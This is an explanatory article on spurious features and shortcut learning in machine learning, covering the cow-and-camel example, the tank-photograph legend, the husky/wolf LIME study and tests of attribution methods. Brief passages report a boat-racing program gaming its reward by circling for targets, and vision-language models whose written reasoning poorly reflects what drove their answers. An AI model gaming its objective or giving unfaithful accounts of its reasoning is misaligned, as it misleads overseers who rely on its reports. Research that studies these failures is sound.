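# Which features to rely on in unfamiliar circumstances, and how spurious features mislead

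## What it means to rely on a feature when circumstances change

In machine learning, a training program works out a decision rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule down. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, with an answer, such as the name of the animal or the diagnosis. The program uses a few hundred or a few million of these pairs to produce a *model*, a rule that turns new inputs into answers. A *feature* is any property of the input that the model's decision can depend on. It may be a recorded variable, like age, or a pattern the model has learned to detect in the pixels, like a hump or a patch of green.

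A *core feature* is relevant to the answer because of what the task is, as an animal's shape is when the task is to name the animal. Other features only occurred alongside the answer in the training examples, and a model that depends on them can fail in new surroundings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists the many names under which researchers have studied this failure, including "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reacting to its questioners' faces.

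### A thousand photographs

In a common thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a model learns to classify cows and camels from pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The model labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it misclassifies cows at the beach.

A numerical example shows that the model has done exactly what its makers asked. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Of the 500 cows, 475 (95%) stand on grass and 25 on sand, and the proportions are reversed for the camels. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses similar proportions in a test problem based on the same story, in which the background matches the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time. Suppose also that the model can detect two features, background and shape. It always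 reads the background correctly, but shape identifies the animal only 90% of the time, because some animals face the camera or stand behind a bush. Errors about shape are equally common on grass and on sand.

*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation, fits the model to minimise its average error on the training data.

Among the photographs with grass, cows outnumber camels by 475 to 25, or 19 to 1. Among those with a cow-like shape, cows outnumber camels by 450 to 50, or 9 to 1. Since the errors about shape are unrelated to the background, the odds multiply and their logarithms add. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves this addition rule for any two features that are independent once the answer is fixed. So grass adds ln 19 ≈ 2.94 towards "cow" and sand adds the same amount towards "camel", while shape adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 towards whichever animal it resembles. The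 total starts at zero because the two animals are equally common. The best guess is "cow" if the final total is positive and "camel" if it is negative.

When the features agree, the total is 5.14 and the odds are 171 to 1. When they conflict, the background's 2.94 is larger than the shape's 2.20, which leaves 0.75 in favour of the background, or odds of 19 to 9. The decision therefore always follows the background, and a conflicting shape only lowers the confidence from about 99% to 68%.

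A direct count gives the same result. Shape and background conflict in about 140 of the 1,000 photographs, and in those the background is right about 95 times and shape about 45 times. A model that followed shape would get 900 photographs right instead of 950, so ordinary training would select against it. This also happens outside small made-up examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for linear regression, that relying on such a correlation can improve accuracy as long as new data resemble the old. Real neural networks may rely on the background even when shape predicts better, since they tend to learn easy features first.

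### The same rule in a different place

An *environment*, or *domain*, is one set of circumstances under which people collect data, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. *In-distribution accuracy* is a model's accuracy on new data from the training environments, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is its accuracy on data from other environments. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the model is used on. Even a mild shift can lower accuracy. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 204 image models on a second version of a well-known photograph collection, assembled in the same way a decade later. Every model lost more than 10% of its accuracy.

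In the cow and camel example, the rule that classifies by background has an accuracy equal to the share of animals standing on their usual ground. It scores 95% on new photographs from the original places. On a ranch where both animals stand on grass half the time and on sand half the time, the background carries no information and the rule scores 50%. Where the pattern reverses, with 95% of cows on the beach and 95% of camels in meadows, it scores 5%. A rule that classifies by shape scores 90% in all of these places, provided that the shape detector works equally well in each. The background rule is therefore better only when more than 90% of the animals are on their usual ground.

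Average accuracy also obscures the background rule's failures in the original data. A *group* consists of the examples that share an answer and a value of the misleading feature, so there are four groups here: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. In every environment, including the training data, the background rule gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong. But only 25 of the 1,000 training photographs show cows on sand, so hardly anyone looking at the average would notice. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule.

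Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured such gaps in real networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of their models learned to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, among whom blond men were rare. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Measuring accuracy by group also has a limit, because the examples within a group can change. For instance, the cows on sand in a new country may belong to a breed that the training photographs barely include. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that several methods designed to protect the worst group lose accuracy under such changes.

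### How a feature comes to predict the answer

Whether a feature will keep predicting the answer depends partly on why it predicted it before. Three diagrams show the main possibilities. An arrow means "influences".

```
The feature causes the answer
    drought (feature) ──► harvest (answer)

The answer causes the feature
    skin cancer (answer) ──► look of the lesion (feature)

Something else connects them
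    background (feature) ◄── place ──► animal (answer)
    background (feature) ──► photo is in the data ◄── animal (answer)
```

A *causal feature* is a variable that influences the quantity to be predicted, as drought influences the harvest. A causal feature that influences the quantity directly is a *causal parent*. A warm ocean current that causes the drought is also a causal feature of the harvest, but not a parent. Many researchers expect causal relationships to hold when circumstances change, because they think a mechanism works the same way whatever its inputs.

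An *anti-causal feature* is a variable that the predicted quantity influences, as a disease influences its symptoms. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that predicting a cause from its effect is common. For example, when a person writes a 7, the intention to write that digit causes the image, and a model must recover the intention from the image. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest testing the direction by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label, meaning the answer the model is trained to predict. If the label is a laboratory's finding about the tissue of a mole, retouching a photograph of the mole would not change it, so the cancer is the cause and the image is its effect. But retouching might change the opinion of a doctor who judges the mole by eye, so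 the image is the cause when that opinion is the label.

In the last diagram, neither variable influences the other. They may be correlated because they share a cause. In an example from *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (2024), a photograph's location affects both the scenery and which animals appear. The correlation may also come from how people collected the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset, whether or not it is among films in general. Both kinds of correlation can change while every causal mechanism stays the same, for example when the photographs come from another place or the model is applied to all films.

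The core feature of a task need not be a causal one. The animal's shape is anti-causal if the answer is the species, because shape is an effect of species, but it helped cause the answer if the answer is a label someone typed after looking at the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with two fictional students arguing over this point.

### Spurious and non-causal are different ideas

In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes the two senses as non-causal and non-robust. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. In 44% of the papers the test was whether the correlation carries over to new data, in 36% whether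 it is relevant to the task, and in only 4% whether it is causal.

In unfamiliar circumstances, the sense that matters is the one about whether a relationship carries over. A *spurious feature* predicts the answer in the training data through a relationship that may not hold elsewhere. A *shortcut*, such as the background rule, is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works on the training data.

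A feature can be non-causal without being spurious in this sense. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night sky and the height of the tide. Neither affects the other, but the phase of the moon drives both, so a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness, and the moon's cycle is stable. Brightness serves here as a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about an unrecorded cause, although a street lamp next to the light meter would make it unreliable. Symptoms are a more familiar example. A fever does not cause the infection, but it helps doctors diagnose it.

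We can calculate how much accuracy is lost by discarding such features. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy model in which the answer equals its cause plus random noise, and a symptom equals the answer plus more noise, each noise having variance 1. Predicting from the cause alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both is their average, which has an error of ½. If a new environment pushes the symptom up by an amount *c*, the error of the averaging rule becomes ½ + *c*²/4, so using the cause alone is better only if *c* exceeds about 1.4. Pfister and colleagues also prove a broader result for their setting. The best set of predictors that still carries over to new environments contains the causal parents, and can also contain effects of the answer if the changes between environments leave those effects undisturbed.

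Effects of the answer need care for two reasons. First, the answer may become more or less common, even though its effects still depend on it as before. Suppose that only one animal in 100 in a new place is a cow. A cow-like shape still multiplies the odds of a cow by 9, but that now raises them only from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11, so an animal with that shape is probably a camel. A model that knows the new frequency can correct for this. Second, some effects disappear in new circumstances. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the disease, but only because doctors insert it, so it is missing in patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

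We also have to specify which circumstances we mean by "elsewhere". As Bell and Wang observe, no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so if we required features to work everywhere, every feature would be spurious. The background of a cow photograph is a reliable guide for someone who will only ever work with photographs from the same pastures.

### Three policies

Someone using a model in a new place has, broadly, three options. They can use every predictive feature, as ordinary training does, use only the features that seem likely to stay reliable, or wait for some data from the new circumstances and then decide how to use the other features. For the cows and camels, the three options score as follows.

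| Policy | Original places | Background uninformative | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Use shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Decide after seeing the new place | 95% | 90% | 95% |

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how the approach in the bottom row can work even though nobody has supplied the answers in the new place. The method treats the stable feature's predictions as provisional answers and uses them to learn what the unstable feature indicates there. In the reversed place, 95% of the animals on sand are cows, and the shape detector will classify 86% of them as cows (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The detector's 10% error rate is known from training, and correcting for it gives (0.86 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.95, the true share of cows. The model can now treat sand as a sign of cows.

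A synthetic test in the same paper had a similar design. The stable feature was right 75% of the time, while the unstable one was right 95% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, a method restricted to the stable feature scored about 75%, and the adapted model scored 89%.

But adaptation requires a supply of inputs from the new place before the model can be trusted there, and someone must already know which feature is stable. The guarantee behind it also depends on the two features erring independently, which was true in the cow and camel example only by assumption. However, Stanford HAI reports that on many of the standard data sets for testing models in new environments, models that exploit every correlation in the training data also do well out of distribution.

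## The tank photographs and the cloudy day

The best-known story about a spurious feature concerns a neural network, a model made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjusted in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) gives the usual version. The US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks, so its researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then correctly classified all 100 *held-out* photographs, the ones not used in training. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than guessing. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

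Yudkowsky warns that the story may not be true, having never found an original source for it.

### Where the story came from

Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions from several decades and found that almost every detail varies. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the network relies on clouds, shadows, the time of day or the trees. Branwen thinks that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of the AI research of their day, established the story in print with *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They call it a legend, and in their version the weather is reversed, with the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Jeff Kaufman, who looked for the source in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out the word "legend".

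In *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron (an early kind of neural network) was only measuring the total light. He gave no names or dates for this story, but he was more specific about a friend in Italy whose perceptron could tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner of the page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using this difference. By Minsky's account, early machines did make this kind of mistake, whether or not the tank story is true.

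In a real project in 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal and N.C. Randall described it in a 1964 paper. In a 1991 recollection that Branwen reproduces, Kanal wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so the team could not publish the results.

At about the same time, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. In a 2013 email that Branwen also quotes, Fredkin recalled standing up afterwards and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. The network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. Branwen guesses that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and that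 people repeated the objection until others took it for a finding. The Army had classified the reports, so the researchers could not correct the story.

If that guess is right, the objection was probably mistaken. A 1962 report from the project describes preparing the images with a Laplacian, an operation that "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest form, a Laplacian adds up the brightness of a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the brightness of the point itself. If the whole picture becomes brighter by an amount *b*, the sum and the amount subtracted both rise by 4*b*, so the result is unchanged. The Laplacian preserves the edges of shadows as well as the outline of a tank, so it does not by itself rule out the version in which the network relied on shadows. However, Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have similar lighting.

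Branwen concludes that the story probably never happened, mostly because evidence is missing. No report describes the failure, no witness has come forward, and Kanal remembered the project as a success. Secrecy could explain some of this, but declassified reports have had half a century to appear. People still use the story in teaching. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, offers it as a classic example while calling it a legend.

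### Why the held-out photographs could not help

The reasoning in the story is sound even if the events are fictional. The 200 photographs fall into only two of four possible cells.

| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 100 | 0 |
| No tank | 0 | 100 |

A rule that looks for tanks and a rule that looks for clouds disagree only on photographs that show tanks without clouds or clouds without tanks, and the researchers took neither kind. Holding out half of the photographs doesn't change this. Each half has 50 photographs with both tanks and clouds and 50 with neither, so both rules score 100% on the training photographs and on the held-out ones. Even 200,000 photographs would not help if the researchers took them in the same way, because the same two kinds would be missing.

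The perfect score on the held-out photographs rules out memorisation. A network that had memorised its training pictures and guessed on all others would get 100 new ones right with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. But the tank rule and the cloud rule would both produce a perfect score, so the score is no evidence for one over the other.

A cleverer analysis of the same 200 pictures would not show which rule is correct either, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a huge number of rules fit any set of examples. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms. A rule can answer "yes" or "no" to each form, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that power. Each labelled picture halves the number of rules that still fit, but 200 halvings make almost no difference. The learning method has to select among the remaining rules by its *inductive bias*, its built-in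 tendency to favour some rules over others.

Whether the network chooses the right rule depends on what the Army wanted, which the photographs don't show. A stranger given the two piles of photographs might reasonably think the task was to sort them by weather. Someone who inspected the network might discover which rule it had learned, but would still need to know the task's purpose to say whether that rule was right.

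Very little extra information is needed to tell the rules apart. Suppose the answer depends only on the weather and whether there is a tank. Four rules fit the original photographs, because two combinations of tank and weather never appear in them, and the answer for each could be "yes" or "no".

| Answer "yes" if | Tank in sunshine | Empty wood under cloud |
|---|---|---|
| there is a tank | yes | no |
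| it is cloudy | no | yes |
| there is a tank and it is cloudy | no | no |
| there is a tank or it is cloudy | yes | yes |

A photograph of an empty wood under cloud, labelled "no", eliminates the second and fourth rules. A photograph of a tank in sunshine, labelled "yes", then eliminates the third. So these two photographs identify the intended rule, provided the network never misreads a picture.

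Changing what the network learns takes more photographs that break the link between tanks and weather. Suppose the network always reads the weather correctly but recognises a camouflaged tank only 90% of the time. If the researchers add two such photographs to the 100 they train on, the cloud rule is still right 98% of the time (100 of 102), and ordinary training will still lead the network to use it. They would need to add 12, six of each missing combination of scene and weather, to bring the cloud rule below 90%. It would have been easier to photograph both scenes in both kinds of weather from the start. Some researchers have instead built game-playing agents that keep both interpretations open.

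### Models that tie on the test

In the cow and camel example, the background predicted the animal better than its shape did, so ordinary training favored the background. In the tank story, the weather and the presence of a tank predict the label equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details of the training may then determine which model results, and the models can behave differently in new circumstances.

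Dreyfus and Dreyfus had made much the same point in 1992. They wrote that two networks that learned the same cases from different starting configurations could agree on all of those cases but disagree completely on new ones. They saw little reason to trust either network's answer to a new case.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the initial connection strengths. On ordinary held-out photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so two randomly chosen networks would typically differ by nearly 3 points. A network's score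 on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones, so picking the network that did best on ordinary photographs would not have helped.

Most of the failure was common to all 50 networks, though. Pixelation lowered their accuracy by 56 points on average, and the seed accounts for only a few points either way. With a strong change in brightness, their average accuracy was 60.7% and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed matters much more for some changes than for others.

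Testing on pixelated pictures also reveals little about shortcuts, since pixelation damages every feature in the picture. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the tank story. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and the versions again differed only in their seeds. All of them agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then tested whether each version rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to one about a man or to one about a woman. Across the versions, the correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions thus relied on the stereotype much more than others, a difference the ordinary test barely showed.

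### Does the story exaggerate the danger?

Branwen thinks the tank story is misleading and would rather people stopped telling it. Engineers now rarely train an image network on 100 photographs alone. They usually start with a network that has already learned from a million varied pictures in a thousand categories, which no single trick could tell apart. They standardise the brightness, and train on copies that they have randomly cropped, recoloured or brightened. They can also check which parts of a picture influence the network's answer, and would notice if the tank had no effect.

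Branwen also sees few real cases of systems that became useless in practice. Some famous examples do not count, such as the network that recognised wolves by snow, because its makers trained it badly on purpose. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros that Branwen discusses, a car detector scored 57% on the collection it was trained on and 36% on another, a large drop, but it had clearly learned something about cars. Branwen also expects the problem to limit itself, because a system's mistakes in use become new training examples. Branwen worries more about badly chosen goals, which more representative data would not fix. For example, a boat-racing program circled to hit targets instead of finishing the race.

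Much of this is convincing about brightness, but the usual precautions work best against shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Branwen's list of real cases includes a shortcut that nobody had anticipated. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich hired students to photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, and they photographed one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The resulting model did surprisingly well, but a map of the influential parts of each picture showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Standardising the brightness would not have removed the bubbles, and held-out photographs from the same sessions would have contained them too.

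The shortage of known cases is also weak evidence that the problem is rare. Developers who test only on held-out data from the same source will not discover such a failure, so the published cases must be an undercount, though nobody knows by how much. A model's mistakes also go uncorrected unless someone finds out the right answer, which may take years when the model misses a tumour.

One disagreement is over whether a model failed at all. Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that a commercial network for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if a doctor had marked the skin around it with purple ink. Branwen argues that the ink is evidence of the doctor's concern, and that a model may be right to use it if doing so improves diagnosis in real clinics. D'Amour and colleagues treat the ink as spurious because they expect the model to help doctors judge a lesion before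 anyone has marked it. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the doctor marks the skin before or after using the model.

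## Huskies, wolves and snow: finding out which feature a model uses

For their paper *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a model that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, to find out whether people would notice that something was wrong with it. The story is usually retold as if the researchers had trained a neural network to tell the animals apart and were surprised to find that it had learned to detect snow.

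"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a model trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

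The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's answers. The model was right about eight, but misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. Nobody took comparable pictures in the tank story. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the students the same photographs, with the parts that most influenced the model's answers marked, and asked again.

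| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the test was fairly easy. Both mistakes pointed to snow, and almost half of the students had already thought of it. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

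The same paper also describes a shortcut that the researchers did not plant. A model that sorted online newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

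### How LIME works

The explanations came from a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. For one photograph and one possible answer, such as "wolf", it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
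3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Fit a simple linear model that estimates this probability from which patches are visible, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

```
Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²  +  Ω(g),     where π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)
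```

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. *f(z)* is the original model's probability for a copy, and *g(z)* is the linear estimate of that probability. *D(z)* is the distance between the copy and the original, and the width *σ* sets how quickly a copy loses importance as that distance grows. The last term, Ω(*g*), keeps the explanation short. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite if more than a chosen number of patches had a nonzero weight, and zero otherwise.

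Suppose a photograph of a husky has only three patches: snow, the dog's face and some trees. There are eight possible copies, so we can use them all. We let *D*² be the number of grey patches in a copy, and choose *σ* so that each grey patch halves the copy's importance.

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" | Importance of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| snow, face, trees | 0.90 | 1 |
| snow, face | 0.80 | ½ |
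| snow, trees | 0.90 | ½ |
| face, trees | 0.10 | ½ |
| snow | 0.80 | ¼ |
| face | 0.10 | ¼ |
| trees | 0.20 | ¼ |
| none | 0.20 | ⅛ |

In this set-up, a patch's weight is the average change in probability when that patch goes from grey to visible, with the more important copies counting for more. Uncovering the snow raises the probability by 0.80 if the face and trees are both visible, by 0.70 if only the face or only the trees are visible, and by 0.60 if neither is. These four cases count in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, so the weight for snow is (4 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.70 + 0.60) / 9 ≈ 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the trees and −0.03 for the face, so the model called this husky a wolf because of the snow.

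The weights depend on choices unrelated to the model. The weight for snow approaches 0.80 when *σ* is very small, because only the copies closest to the original matter, and 0.70 when *σ* is very large, because all copies count equally. Real photographs also have too many patches for LIME to try every combination. By default, it uses 50 patches and samples 1,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible copies, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

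Van Busschbach's bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), describes a small re-creation of the husky test with 5,000 copies per photograph. LIME again marked mostly snow in the pictures that the model classified as wolves, but the marked patches shifted somewhat with the random seed, the number of copies, and whether the hidden patches were grey or black. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that the weights settle near a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. Using more copies would therefore remove the dependence on the seed, but it would not show which fill colour or width is right.

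A more basic problem appeared when van Busschbach asked LIME to explain why the model had correctly answered "husky" for an image of a dog without snow. LIME gave every patch a weight of zero. The model had answered "husky" because there was no snow, and greying out patches never adds any, so the model gave the same answer for every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues had pointed out a similar gap: if a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch contains the reason.

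### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

LIME is one of many *attribution* methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a model's answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether such methods, and some other kinds of explanation, reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't already looking for it.

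The researchers planted shortcuts in models that estimated children's ages from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. In one case they pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model used the tag, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and counted how many it then moved to the youngest group. They compared models that moved more than 85% of these X-rays with normal models that moved fewer than 10%.

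Four of the methods they tested trace an answer back through the network to individual pixels. When an X-ray had a tag, these methods highlighted it. Their maps for the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with a map showing only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. For X-rays without a tag, the maps did not clearly show that the model had a shortcut, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

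Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the model's answers. Among people who also saw explanations but had no warning about shortcuts, it fell to 3 for each of the three kinds of explanation, which was not low enough to count as rejecting the model. Among people who were warned, only those using a method called TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

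These results fit with the husky experiment, where snow was plainly visible in half of the photographs and many students suspected it from the start. But Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME. Other researchers are more hopeful about finding unknown shortcuts, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some existing methods may be able to find them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced answers to particular regions of particular training pictures and found shortcuts that ordinary attribution missed.

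In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues offered a reason why attribution methods raise false alarms. They trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. For the first set, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. For the second, they put it on half of each, and for the third they left it out. The first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. On pictures like its training data, it ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

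The five attribution methods in the study were mostly responding to how much the watermark stood out. All of them gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever set of networks they were explaining. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, and only 2% or 3% was due to whether the watermark had been informative in training or equally common on cats and dogs. A Laplacian, the edge-detecting operation from the 1962 tank project, produced similar maps without using a network.

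The study used one type of network with default settings and, again, did not test LIME. LIME runs the model on every altered copy, so a watermark the model ignores should have a weight near zero, unless the grey fill itself affects the answer. For the methods Clark and colleagues did test, a bright patch over a watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Changing the feature

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature, leave the rest of the picture alone, and count how many of the model's answers change. Greying out a patch is a crude intervention of this kind, but it produces pictures unlike any a camera takes. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

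Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that could also cause errors, so they made two versions. In one, the new background came from another picture in the same category, and in the other it came from a category chosen at random. ResNet-50, a standard network, was right about 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with same-category backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. Accuracy was about 20 points lower with random backgrounds than on the originals, but about 14 of those points were also lost with same-category backgrounds, so the kind of background accounts for only 6. Across the networks they tested, the gap between same-category and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on the whole of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 after training on the nine categories alone.

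Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. This figure is a worst case and does not measure how often such combinations occur in real photographs.

Recent models still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them on objects pasted onto increasingly unrelated scenes. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most and the least related backgrounds. When the object was removed, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from a thousand possible answers. The harm came mostly from natural landscapes. With some backgrounds, more often human surroundings, accuracy improved as the background became less related to the object.

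Researchers can also use interventions to check newer models' written explanations. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an editing program to remove one object from each photograph, then measured how far eight models' answers shifted and whether their explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations would mention an object more often when removing it shifted the answers more. The correlation was weak, at 0.13 and 0.20 on two sets of questions when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.26 and 0.30 when they answered first. Editing itself caused some of the shift. When the program redrew the pictures without removing anything, one model's answers still shifted 36% to 57% as far as they did when it removed an object.

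The main weakness of an intervention is that someone has to decide what to change. Xiao and colleagues swapped backgrounds because earlier work had pointed to them, and nobody would have thought to swap the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs without the map that drew attention to them. Attribution can therefore suggest features to test, even if it's unreliable as proof. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar two-stage search for text, which screens candidate features before testing them on edited examples.

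### Whether the model should use the feature

Even a perfect test of which features a model uses wouldn't show whether it should use them. As Clark and colleagues point out, a model can make equally good use of causal features, anti-causal features and features that only share a cause with the answer, and an attribution map looks the same in each case. Changing the picture doesn't distinguish them either, because it measures how the model responds to a feature, not how that feature is related to the animal.

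A model may also benefit from using a feature that predicts nothing. If a watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, a network can learn to subtract it from the picture, which makes the animal underneath easier to identify. Its answers then depend on the watermark, but it isn't using the watermark as a shortcut. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on such pictures did about equally well with and without watermarks, so trying to stop them from using the watermark could only have done harm.

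Backgrounds are a harder case. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on the original pictures needed the background to get about 35% of them right. Training on random backgrounds instead raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points, but lowered it on the originals. They note that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred. As with the cows and camels, whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often objects will appear in unusual places. The students who stopped trusting the wolf detector already knew that huskies are often out in the snow.

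## A small network offered an easy feature and a hard one

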